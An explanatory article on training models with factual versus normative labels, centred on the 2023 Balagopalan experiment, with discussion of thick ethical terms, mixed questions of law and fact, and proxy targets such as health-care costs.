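# Training machine learning models to judge what should be done, not only what is the case

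## Factual questions, normative questions and how a model learns to answer either

Websites, courts and banks use machine learning models, programs that learn a task from examples, to help decide whether to take down a post, release a defendant before trial or grant a loan. These decisions are normative, meaning that they concern "what we should or shouldn't do", in the words of the University of Toronto's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*. But many of these models learn from answers to questions about what is the case or what will happen.

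Suppose a reader flags this comment under a local news story: "Whoever dreamed up this damn parking scheme should be ashamed." The site could ask whether the comment contains an obscene word, whether other readers will report it, and whether to remove it.

Asking whether a comment contains an obscene word calls for a factual classification, which sorts an item by whether some feature is present. With a fixed list of obscene words, the answer takes one look-up. Without a list, somebody has to decide whether "damn" counts. People will disagree, but still about what the comment contains. A person's answer to such a question is a factual label.

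A model that estimates whether readers will report a comment is predicting an outcome. Nobody knows the answer when the comment appears, and the later record of whether readers reported it is called an outcome label. Models of this kind run at very large scale. For example, the social network X released an update of its feed code in May 2026 in which a model predicts how users will react to each post.

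Deciding whether the site should remove the comment is a normative judgment. Such judgments are about whether an item breaks a stated rule, or what someone should do about it, and a person's answer is a normative label. No later event proves the answer right, so people defend it with reasons. According to *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), this means showing that the decision fits the rules meant to govern it.

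Whether a comment contains an obscene word, whether readers report it and whether it should be removed can easily have different answers. A comment that quotes an obscene insult to object to it contains the word, but it may draw no reports and arguably should stay. A polite comment that gives a councillor's home address contains no obscene word but should probably be removed. Hundreds of readers may report an unpopular opinion on a site whose rules allow it.

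### From facts to violations

The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals moved from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought" without explaining the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes the dispute over what he meant. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, Hume held that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows validly from purely factual premises. Other interpreters think he made the narrower claim that people cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval, though once they have the moral concepts they may draw some moral conclusions from facts. The parking comment raises the same difficulty on either reading, because the fact that it contains the word "damn" does not justify removing it until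 somebody adds that comments like that ought to be removed.

A rule adds just that. Balagopalan and colleagues wrote guidelines for an imaginary discussion forum, under which a comment may not stay if it makes negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive personal characteristics, if it threatens a person or group, or if it uses obscene language. Each of these conditions is a factual predicate, a fact that the rule names as the condition for its being broken. Given the rule, the rest looks like logic:

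violation = negative remarks OR threat OR obscene language

Hume's objection doesn't apply here, because the rule already contains the "ought". Anyone who accepts the guidelines and finds obscene language in the comment has to accept that the comment breaks them. This suggests an engineering shortcut. Developers could train a model to detect the predicates, which sounds easier and more objective, and then use an if-then statement to determine whether the rule was broken. Balagopalan and colleagues call this approach "seemingly reasonable" but report that it fails, because people who judged violations directly answered differently from people who only reported features. If the logic is sound, the problem must be in how people decide that a predicate applies.

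### Words that describe and judge at once

Part of the difficulty is that some words both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "selfish" and "rude" thick terms. Calling an act selfish describes it (the person put herself first) and ordinarily also criticizes her for it. "Bad" is a thin term because it condemns but describes almost nothing. When a rule uses a predicate that depends on a thick term, applying the predicate looks like checking a fact, but it may already require the judgment that the rule was supposed to produce.

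Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that the meanings of words like "rude" let us infer an evaluation from a fact. If a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, she held, then it is rude, and anyone who accepts the first claim and denies the second is inconsistent. Since calling something rude condemns it, an evaluation would follow from a plain description. Pekka Väyrynen's survey of the debate, *Thick Ethical Concepts* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the common reply, which applies the same argument to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. On that argument, if an act is an overt sexual display, then it is lewd, and therefore bad in a certain way. Many people accept that an act is an overt sexual display and deny that it is bad in that way, without contradicting themselves, so the description cannot have contained the condemnation. Foot's defenders can answer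 that refusing to call the act lewd may be like refusing to call a dried plum a prune, which it is whether or not anyone is willing to use the word.

People designing a labelling task don't need to settle whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning or only part of how people use it. In either case, two labellers can see the same features and choose different labels because one shares the values behind the word and the other rejects them.

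"Toxic" is the thick word that matters most in moderation. Perspective API's *How it Works*, which describes a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The definition combines an evaluation, which includes Foot's own example, "rude", with a prediction about the comment's effect. The service scores profanity separately from toxicity, so the parking comment could rate high on one and low on the other.

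People disagree about which comments are "toxic". *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people in which LGBTQ+ respondents, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. The answers vary with people's experience of abuse, which suggests that some respondents were judging what a person should have to tolerate. Disagreement alone would not show that the word is evaluative, since people also disagree about whether a dog is "large".

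Other fields also have words that both describe and advise. Balagopalan and colleagues use "aggressive" in a made-up pet code for an apartment building. Calling a dog aggressive describes how it carries itself and also warns against having it around. Similarly, someone who calls a person "creditworthy" is both summarizing her finances and recommending lending to her.

### The same difficulty in court

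The experience of courts, which have long tried to separate finding facts from applying rules, suggests that plainer words would not remove the problem. A recent asylum case shows how much can remain undecided after everyone agrees on what happened. Douglas Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman in El Salvador had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family, that men had repeatedly threatened him after he moved house, and that one of them had assaulted him. The immigration judge believed him. US law makes asylum available to people who have suffered "persecution" or have a well-founded fear of it, and the judge concluded that these facts did not amount to persecution. Under the precedent he applied, death threats count as past persecution only when they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm.

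Before the Supreme Court decided *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), the lower appeals courts had split over how to review immigration authorities' conclusions about persecution. Some deferred to the authorities on the whole conclusion. Others deferred on the facts but decided for themselves whether those facts met the legal standard, though they did not always separate the two questions consistently. The justices unanimously chose deference on both, based on the statute and an earlier decision. They acknowledged that the determination "turns on more than just the facts".

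Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact, and they disagree about whether the two are really different. Newman (2026), a federal appeals judge, argues in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* that they remain distinct. He regards applying a standard to settled facts as legal work, because it gives a broadly worded standard a more specific meaning. Pardo and Allen, in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, argue that law and fact do not differ in kind and that the labels only allocate the authority to decide, for pragmatic reasons. The Supreme Court took a similar but weaker position in 1985, when it said that the choice of label is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". Nunn (2021), in *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice*, takes a more moderate view. He argues that any first-year law student can sort the questions at the two extremes, but that the line between them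 is hard to draw. The Court has described that line as "slippery," "elusive," and "vexing".

Newman recounts an older exchange about instructions much like the engineer's if-then statement. In 1881 Oliver Wendell Holmes, not yet a Supreme Court justice, thought a court could give a jury hypothetical instructions for every set of facts it might find. Francis Bohlen, a scholar of injury law, answered in 1924 that circumstances combine in too many ways for anyone to write such instructions in advance, so a court can offer only general directions. Negligence law supports Bohlen's view, since its standard is rarely more exact than reasonable care under the circumstances, and courts mostly leave juries to apply it.

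If a forum bans "threatening" comments, somebody has to decide which comments are threatening. If the company running the forum passes that job to paid labellers and calls it fact-finding, it has given them the decision, probably without noticing.

### How a model learns an answer

Developers usually automate the answering of any of these questions with supervised learning. A developer collects items, such as comments, case files or loan applications, and attaches a label to each. The model takes in an item and returns a number. A training procedure compares that number with the label, adjusts the model's settings to shrink the gap slightly, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developer then tests the model on labelled items held back from training. If training has worked, the model gives a new item roughly the label that the original labelling process would have given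 it.

The number is a score, commonly between 0 and 1. If 20 people label the parking comment and 14 of them answer yes, a well-fitted model should score similar comments near 0.7. The labels determine what the score estimates, so 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the comment is "bad".

| Question behind the labels | Kind of label | What a score of 0.7 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Does the comment use obscene language? | Factual | Seven in ten labellers would say that it does |
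| Will readers report it? | Outcome | Seven in ten comments like it draw a report |
| Does it break the forum's rules? | Normative | Seven in ten labellers would call it a violation |

The same code fits all three models to the same comments. Each model returns a number between 0 and 1, and a site can label any of these numbers "remove". But a model learns to answer the question its labellers answered, whatever the developer later calls the output.

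Even published descriptions of a single system can leave that question unclear. When Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, Google's *When computers learn to swear* explained that the system scored a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called "toxic" or likely to make someone leave a conversation. Coral, which makes commenting software for news sites, described the training data in its documentation as databases of accepted and rejected comments. Google's account is first-hand, but the two kinds of data would produce different models. A rejection is a moderator's decision under a site's rules, while a "toxic" label is an opinion about the comment from someone who may not be considering whether to remove it.

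A score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. Coral's software had a default toxicity threshold of 0.8, which each site could change.

The system can make two kinds of mistake at any threshold. A false positive is an item that the system treats as a violation although it is not one by the chosen standard, such as a legitimate email in the spam folder. A false negative is a violation that the system lets through. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives. As Google points out, there is no special reason to use 0.5 if one kind of mistake is worse than the other or if violations are very rare, say one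 email in ten thousand. Someone has to assign a value to how bad each kind of mistake is, which is itself a normative judgment, and a short formula then converts the two values into a threshold.

Whether a moderation decision counts as an error depends on the chosen standard. Suppose that most labellers count "damn" as obscene language, a model trained on their factual labels flags the parking comment, and the site removes it. The removal is correct according to those labels. But if most people who judged the comment directly under the forum's guidelines would have allowed it, the removal is a false positive, and a developer who tests only against factual labels will not detect it.

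In content moderation, detecting a feature such as obscene language is different from deciding that a post breaks a platform's rules. In bail and sentencing, courts consult risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but a judge must still decide whether that likelihood justifies holding or punishing the person. In lending, a model estimates the chance that an applicant will miss payments, and the lender must decide how much risk to accept and who should get a loan.

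## What changes when people label violations instead of facts

Most of the evidence that factual and normative labels differ comes from one experiment, which Balagopalan and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in May 2023. According to *Study*, an MIT News article by Zewe from the same month, the experiment grew out of a project on how a model can justify its predictions. While collecting data for that project, the researchers noticed that people sometimes answered differently about the same item depending on whether they were describing it or applying a rule to it. They designed the experiment to measure this difference and to see whether it carried over into models.

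### Four codes and three sets of instructions

The researchers wrote four codes after looking at similar real policies. Each code lists three factual predicates, and an item breaks the code if any of them applies.

| Code | Items | Features that break the code |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | Photos of people in various outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
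| School meal policy | Photos of food | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Apartment pet code | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Forum guidelines | Online comments | Negative remarks about sensitive personal characteristics; a threat; obscene language |

They wanted features that a model could plausibly learn to detect, so they avoided any that depended on specialist knowledge or on guessing someone's intentions. For example, the meal policy covers sugar but not allergens, and the dress code doesn't mention "sexually provocative" clothes. They kept some vague words, such as "large" and "short".

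They gathered 2,000 items for each code, and 20 people labelled every item under each set of instructions. The labellers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. All lived in the United States or Canada and had an approval rating above 98% for earlier work. Between May 2020 and July 2022, 3,373 people took part. (The separate groups add up to 3,929, presumably because some people worked on more than one code.) Nobody could label the same code under two sets of instructions, so every comparison is between different people.

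A photo might show fried fish with chips and a few peas. In the factual condition, which Balagopalan and colleagues call "descriptive", labellers said whether the meal had high sugar content, whether it contained a significant amount of fried food and whether it had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. They were not told that the school had a policy. The researchers then inferred a violation from a labeller's answers if at least one was yes.

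Labellers in the normative condition read the policy and said whether the meal violated it. Then, on the same screen, they marked which of the three features justified their answer.

A third group, in the descriptive-with-context condition, answered the same questions as the factual group after reading an introduction that mentioned a purpose. The purpose was to identify features relevant to whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", an outfit could be worn in an office or school, a dog would fit in small indoor spaces, or a comment was "respectful". This group did not see the rules either.

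### How far apart the labels were

The researchers scored each item in each condition by the share of its 20 labellers whose answers amounted to a violation. If 12 of 20 people said the fish and chips had at least one of the features, and 9 of 20 in the normative condition said the meal broke the policy, the scores would be 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points.

The gap averaged about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. These averages use the size of each gap regardless of which score was higher, so they would be above zero even if the instructions made no difference. Two groups of 20 people rarely split identically, and when opinion on an item is evenly divided, chance alone produces an average gap of about 12.5 points.

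The average difference, counting direction, is a better guide because chance variation mostly cancels out over 2,000 items. On this measure, the factual condition produced more violations under all four codes, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. For each code, the researchers calculated that a difference this consistent would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring if the instructions did not matter.

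They also tested each item separately, and the share with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. With only 20 people in each condition, this test misses many real differences. If 14 people in one condition and 6 in the other find a violation, the difference is significant, but 13 against 7 is not. The test can also flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the 3.5% figure for comments is no evidence that any particular comment was judged differently under the two sets of instructions.

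As one would expect, differences were mostly more common among contentious items, those with at least 20% disagreement among their factual labels. Almost any labeller will accept a buttoned shirt and full-length trousers under any instructions, but people can argue about whether a skirt is "short". Among contentious meals, 63% showed differences. Comments were an exception, because 4.91% of the uncontentious ones differed significantly, compared with 3.5% of all comments, so the contentious ones must have differed less often.

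The human results are strong for meals and pets, weaker for clothing, and weakest for comments. The weak results for comments are unfortunate because the code for comments is the closest to a task that companies already automate.

### Is the gap only arithmetic?

Someone who asks three questions and treats a single yes as a violation will tend to find more violations than someone who asks one question. Suppose that an item has none of the three features, and that labellers wrongly affirm each feature 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong yes is

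1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271

or about 27%. A labeller who only has to say whether the item breaks the code has one chance to slip, so her error rate might stay at 10%. That is a gap of 17 points, as large as the one for meals and pets, even though both groups see the item in the same way and are equally careful. Mistakes in the other direction do little to offset it, because overlooking a feature changes the result only if the labeller affirms neither of the others.

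The 27% figure depends on the mistakes being independent. If the same careless tenth of labellers said yes to everything, the rate would stay at 10%. Real labellers probably fall between these two cases, so the any-of-three rule likely adds to the gap.

The arithmetic of combining features can't fully explain the gap, however, because the two groups also differed in their yes-or-no answers about single features, which involve no combining. For 11 of the 12 features, people in the normative condition said yes less often. If the gap came only from arithmetic, each feature would be about as likely to differ in either direction, and a result this lopsided in favour of the factual condition would occur about 0.3% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, since the same people answered all three questions for a code. Vague words can't explain the pattern either,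 because although people may disagree about what counts as "large", that alone gives them no reason to say yes less often after reading a rule.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. The normative group marked features as reasons for a verdict. Someone who has decided that a dog may stay has little need to mention that it looks aggressive, and someone who has excluded a dog for its size may not consider its grooming. Part of the difference on single features could therefore come from labelers being asked for reasons rather than from their knowing the rule.

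Applying the any-of-three rule to the features that the normative group marked would help show how much the arithmetic matters, because both groups' answers would then go through the same calculation. Comparing the results with the normative group's own verdicts would also bear on Balagopalan and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that normative judgment is "holistic" and does not divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. If people's verdicts nearly always matched the features they marked, they were following the rule's logic, and knowing the rule only made them less willing to mark a feature as present. If they often marked a feature and still found no violation, they were not applying the rule literally.

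### Checks on context, wording and order

When the researchers told people the setting but not the rule, the answers still differed from normative labels under all four codes, and the difference was significant for as many as half of the contentious items in a code. In the original comparison, only the normative group knew that the dress code was for an office or school. That knowledge could have caused the difference by itself, since a dress that seems revealing at the office may seem ordinary at a party.

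For meals and pets, adding context made no significant difference to the factual answers. The p-values were 0.22 and 0.08, against the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so a small effect on pets remains possible. For comments, context seems to have moved the factual answers further from the normative ones. The share of comments with a significant difference between the two rose from about 4% to 10%. The word "respectful" may be partly responsible, since it is evaluative and could have made labellers quicker to call a remark negative.

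The wording of the verdict might also matter, since people often choose differently when the same option is presented as a gain or as a loss. So the researchers asked some labellers whether items complied with the code instead of whether they violated it, but this made no significant difference.

Another check tested whether the order of the questions affected people's verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Simon and Mahan, in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the likelihood that he committed the act. In the labelling experiment, people reached similar verdicts whether they gave them before or after answering about the features, so the order is unlikely to have lowered the number of violations in the normative condition. The worry about reasons remains, because the check compared people's verdicts and not the features they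 marked.

The checks on wording and order used only part of the data, so they could have missed small effects. The researchers also found that differences in the labellers' age and gender did not explain the result, although they had this information for only some participants.

None of these checks explains the gap. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". Perhaps people take more care to avoid a wrongful accusation than to avoid a wrong description.

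### What the models learned

The researchers next trained models on the labels from each condition. For photos they used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network already trained on a large general collection of pictures. For text they used ALBERT, a compact language model. Each model learned to predict both the violation and the three features. The researchers used about 60% of the items for training, 10% for choosing settings, and the remaining 30% for the final test.

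That test compared every model's predictions with the normative labels, which recorded what people decided after reading the rule. Under all four codes, a model trained on factual labels was less accurate and produced more false positives than one trained on normative labels. The difference was larger for items on which the normative labellers disagreed.

The direction of the errors is unsurprising, since the factual training data contained more violations. If the researchers had tested against factual labels instead, the model trained on normative labels would presumably have looked too lenient. They argue that normative labels are the right standard because such a system is supposed to reproduce people's judgments. Someone who thinks the normative group applied the code too leniently could accept all the results and still prefer the stricter model.

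The researchers compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from other kinds of damage to the training data. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the normative labels, or removing 50 to 95% of the data used for training and choosing settings. The second range is high partly because these models gained little from extra data, so much of it had to be removed to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

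For comments, switching from factual to normative labels improved accuracy more than using a larger model did. Replacing ALBERT with BERT, a larger language model, while keeping the factual labels raised accuracy by 2.12%, whereas keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels raised it by 5.54%. On contentious comments, the larger model added 0.96% and the normative labels added 6.42%. By comparison, the choice between ALBERT and RoBERTa, another language model, changes accuracy on one standard language test by about 0.5%.

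But the difference between the larger model and the better labels was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Whether BERT or ALBERT did better also varied with the random settings at the start of training. Results for comments were noisy, and for some models the drop in accuracy from factual labels was significant on one kind of test but not on another. The figures of 5.54% and 2.12% suggest that labels can matter more than model size, but they don't reliably show how much more.

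Another reason for caution about the text results is that ALBERT may have seen some of the test comments before. The 2,000 comments came from the training portion of CivilComments, a public collection of online comments, and ALBERT had already been trained on that collection. Both versions of the model had this advantage, so it doesn't readily explain why one did better, but a model new to the comments might have shown a larger or smaller gap.

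A preliminary analysis suggests that a model can enlarge the difference between the labels. The human labels for comments differed by less than 8 points on average, but the rates of violations predicted by the model's two versions differed by 13.48% among comments that mentioned men and 14.55% among those that mentioned women. The gap may be larger because comments that mention gender are unusual, or because turning scores into yes-or-no decisions widens it. For example, if 11 of 20 people find a violation in one condition and 9 of 20 in the other, the shares differ by only 10 points, but the majority verdicts are opposite.

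The researchers also checked a larger existing collection of comments, where models trained on factual labels again predicted more violations.

### Limits of the experiment

The labels came from crowd workers in two countries. Content moderators and judges, who apply rules every day, might be more literal or more forgiving than these workers. Zewe reported that the researchers hoped to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers. The researchers also did not assign participants to conditions at random. They mostly released the tasks for one condition after those for another, so the groups could have differed in ways that nobody measured. The number of tasks each person completed also varied. Only 258 people supplied the normative labels for comments, which works out to about 155 comments each on average, and a few very strict or very lenient people who labelled far more than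 that could have shifted the results.

The items were also not typical, because the researchers picked photos and comments in which at least one feature could arguably be present. This left out many easy cases, and a real forum receives plenty of comments that no one would think of removing. The share of items that differed and the models' error rates are therefore poor forecasts of what a company would see with its own data.

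The rules were also invented, and the labels had no real consequences. If people hesitate to find violations because they don't want to do harm, real consequences might make them hesitate more. But they might also feel a stronger duty to enforce a rule that protects somebody. The codes were very short, while a real policy may define its terms and list exceptions. Clearer terms could narrow the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest varying how subjective the features are in future experiments.

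Finally, ResNet-50 and ALBERT are small by current standards, and much more capable models have replaced them. The central finding, a difference in the human labels, does not depend on any model. A stronger model trained on factual labels would probably reproduce those labels more faithfully, including the extra violations. But developers can now also give a language model the written rule and ask for a verdict without training it on labels for that rule, which the experiment did not test.

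### What later studies add

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment, a detailed critique of it or a repetition with current language models. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* quoted outside researchers in 2023, but they discussed automated decisions in general. Some later papers cite the result only in passing. For example, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as background to a comparison between 11 language models and 100 people.

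Independent research supports the broader point that small changes to a labelling task can affect the trained model. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language using five versions of the same task. The choice of version affected both the share of tweets that people labelled as hateful or offensive and the predictions of models trained on their answers. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) extends the approach to language models, with seven of them labelling 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. But it keeps the basic definitions and instructions constant, so it does not compare labelling features with judging violations.

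The best evidence on how language models apply a written rule comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025). In one experiment, 115 people and four models (Llama 3.2, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o) judged whether someone had broken a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs meant to stop pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved service dog breaks the wording of that rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse. Both wording and purpose influenced the judgments of the people and all four models, including in cases the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. The researchers found the same sensitivity in later experiments, which brought the total to 13 models.

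This suggests that a language model given a rule does not simply apply an if-then statement. An automated system that detected a dog and inferred a violation could disagree with the model as well as with people. But Nunes and colleagues did not separately ask factual questions, such as whether the animal was a dog, so they could not measure the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found. Nunes and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's, and the difference was significant for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Asking one model the same question 20 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 20 people, particularly about contentious items.

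Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed 928 home surveillance videos to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked a factual question, whether a crime was happening, and, separately, a normative one, whether somebody should call the police. Human labellers had identified a break-in or theft in 39.4% of the videos. Gemini never identified a crime, GPT-4 did so in 0.5% of its answers and Claude in 12.3%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police about 45% of the time, and GPT-4 did so in 20% of the cases it did not refuse to answer.

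The models were harsher when they had to say what should be done, but this may not reverse the 2023 result, because no stated rule connected the two questions. A person can sensibly call the police about a stranger at the door without being sure that a crime is under way, but can't consistently say that a meal is full of fried food and that it complies with a policy against fried food. All three models are also several generations old.

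*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, released in 2025 and 2026, on 697 scenarios with two equally qualified people from different demographic groups. In a hiring scenario, for example, the models were asked which candidate was likely to get an interview and which one should get it. Each model's score reflects how much more often it treated the two people equally when asked what should happen than when asked what was likely to happen. A score of 0 means that the wording made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, while GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or 0.02 without an instruction to pick one person. Removing one word from a simplified version of the questions could change a model's score by as much as 0.46.

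Some recent models clearly separate a prediction from a recommendation, and others barely do. But predicting who will get an interview is different from checking whether a comment contains a threat. A direct repetition of the 2023 experiment would show a model the same 2,000 comments twice, in separate conversations, asking about the three features in one and giving it the forum's guidelines in the other.

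## Choosing what the model should learn to predict

The 2023 experiment compared factual labels with normative ones, but developers have more than two options. A forum that wants to remove comments automatically could train models to detect threats and obscene language, and remove any comment that contains either. It could predict which comments readers will report, or which ones its moderators would have removed. It could pay people to judge a few thousand comments under its guidelines and train a model on their verdicts. Or, without that training, it could give a language model the guidelines along with each comment.

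| What the system relies on | What it assumes | In its favour | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual features and an if-then rule | People find the same features whether or not they know the rule | Anyone can check each step | It finds violations that people applying the rule would not |
| A future outcome and a threshold | The recorded outcome stands for what the institution cares about | Later events test the predictions | The record measures something else, or the decision changes the outcome |
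| Past official decisions | Officials decided well, under the rule now in force | The labels already exist | The model copies old prejudices |
| Judgments collected for the purpose | The labellers understand the rule and are suitable judges | The labels answer the question at hand | They cost money and depend on who the labellers are |
| A written rule that a language model reads | The text says what the institution wants, and the model reads it as people would | Staff can change the rule without new labels | The model settles whatever the text leaves vague |

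The first four use labels to train a model to predict a quantity, called the target. The fifth relies on what a general-purpose model learned before it was given the rule.

### The case for starting with facts

The results of a facts-first system are easy to check. If a landlord's software rejects a dog for weighing more than 20 kilograms, the owner can weigh the dog, but she would have no similar way to check a model's score of 0.83 for unsuitability. Because the rule is visible, she can also argue that 20 kilograms is the wrong limit. If the landlord agrees, a developer changes one number and keeps all the recorded weights, whereas verdicts people gave under the old limit may no longer hold.

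Fixed rules are also consistent. Software applies a rule the same way every time, so people with the same relevant facts get the same answer whoever handles their case (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*). That lets people plan. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model's estimate of each teenager's accident risk. Parents there no longer know when a child will be able to drive, so they can't plan when to buy a car or whether to move somewhere that requires driving to school.

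Hiding from labellers how their answers will be used also seems to keep prejudice out, much like hiding candidates' names from an examiner. A labeller who knows that a yes will get a comment removed can answer no to protect writers she agrees with. She has less reason to do so if she only reports whether the comment contains a threat and doesn't know what will follow.

But consistency is worth little if the standard is wrong. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. A system built on the factual labels from the 2023 experiment would consistently enforce a stricter standard than the one people applied after reading the rule.

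Defenders can reply that those people were too lenient, and that barring the meal is defensible because the code bars meals with a significant amount of fried food and the labellers found a significant amount. But in a rule, "significant" presumably means enough to justify barring the meal, and labellers who don't know that the school bars meals can't apply the word in that sense. The two groups' judgments still differed when labellers were told that the question was about healthy food.

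Prejudice can also enter through the features, even when the rule is hidden. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used a model to flag welfare claims that might be fraudulent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that the department used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy for fraud, because fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish. A clerk can verify an inaccuracy, but inaccuracies include honest mistakes as well as lies. Investigators later found that the model's errors varied systematically with characteristics such as claimants' age and disability.

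Fixed features also exclude facts that nobody anticipated. Barocas and colleagues describe software used to decide who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One question was whether the applicant had any foot problems, and an assessor answered no for one applicant because that person was an amputee. Any official who met the applicant could have seen that the answer was misleading, but the software had no field for an explanation.

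The facts-first approach therefore suits rules whose conditions are measurements that the rule-makers meant literally, such as an income limit for a tax credit. It suits rules against "aggressive" dogs or "threatening" comments much less well, since a labeller has to make a judgment without knowing how that judgment will be used.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

When a model is trained to predict an outcome, nobody has to judge individual cases, because later records supply the labels. But the recorded event is usually a proxy for what the institution cares about, and the difference between the two can matter greatly.

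US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs who could be offered extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. It was meant to find the patients who needed help most, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so cost was a biased proxy for need even though sicker people generally cost more.

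For example, two patients may have equally severe heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and his care costs $7,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give him the lower score. If the cutoff for extra help falls between their scores, only she will get it. More data or a larger model wouldn't fix this, because the model's cost predictions are already correct. Testing them against the next year's bills wouldn't reveal the problem.

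Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, and then worked with the researchers on a different target. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that combining predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84%.)

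What looks like a corrected measurement mistake may have been a problem with the health system's goal. Barocas and colleagues point out that the system may really have wanted to reduce costs, regardless of who would benefit most from the help. In that case, the target matched the goal. Changing the target helps only if the institution wants what the new target measures.

The health researchers could compare scores with signs of illness, but often nobody can observe the quantity of interest. For such cases, Coston proposes testing whether a model predicts acceptable proxies better than it predicts something it shouldn't. In one of her examples, a model predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. Its predictions correlated at 0.22 with first-year grades and 0.29 with passing the bar exam, but at 0.39 with whether the student was white.

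Those raw correlations can mislead, partly because 93% of the students in the data were white, so Coston's test first adjusts the model's scores separately for each quantity. The test then showed that the model predicted success in law school better than it predicted gender. It could not show the same for race, even for a version of the model that a developer had trained to conceal race. The race result is inconclusive, because the model might have passed with a larger sample, but it is a good reason to reconsider the target.

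### Is predicting outcomes a mistake in general?

Wang and colleagues think that the health-care algorithm's problems are typical. They use the name "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 apparent examples and studied eight closely, including systems used in bail, hiring, child protection and life insurance. They list seven flaws:

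- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is struggling or because she is moving to another city, and tutoring would help only in the first case.
- The target may be a poor proxy, as health-care costs were for illness.
- The training data may not match the setting where the model is used. One hospital model learned that asthma patients had a low risk of readmission, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care.
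- Some outcomes are hard to predict by any method, so even the best model makes many errors.
- Error rates differ between groups. If an outcome is more common in one group, a score that means the same thing for both groups generally can't also give them equal rates of false positives.
- People can't challenge a decision that they don't understand, and handling appeals properly would use up much of the money that automation saves.
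- People adapt to the score. A proposal to allocate kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant would have favoured those whose kidneys failed young, and so weakened the incentive to look after them.

A model can perform much worse in later tests than its developer claimed. The health-care technology company Epic said its model for predicting sepsis had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC measures how often a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, outside researchers measured an AUC of 0.63.

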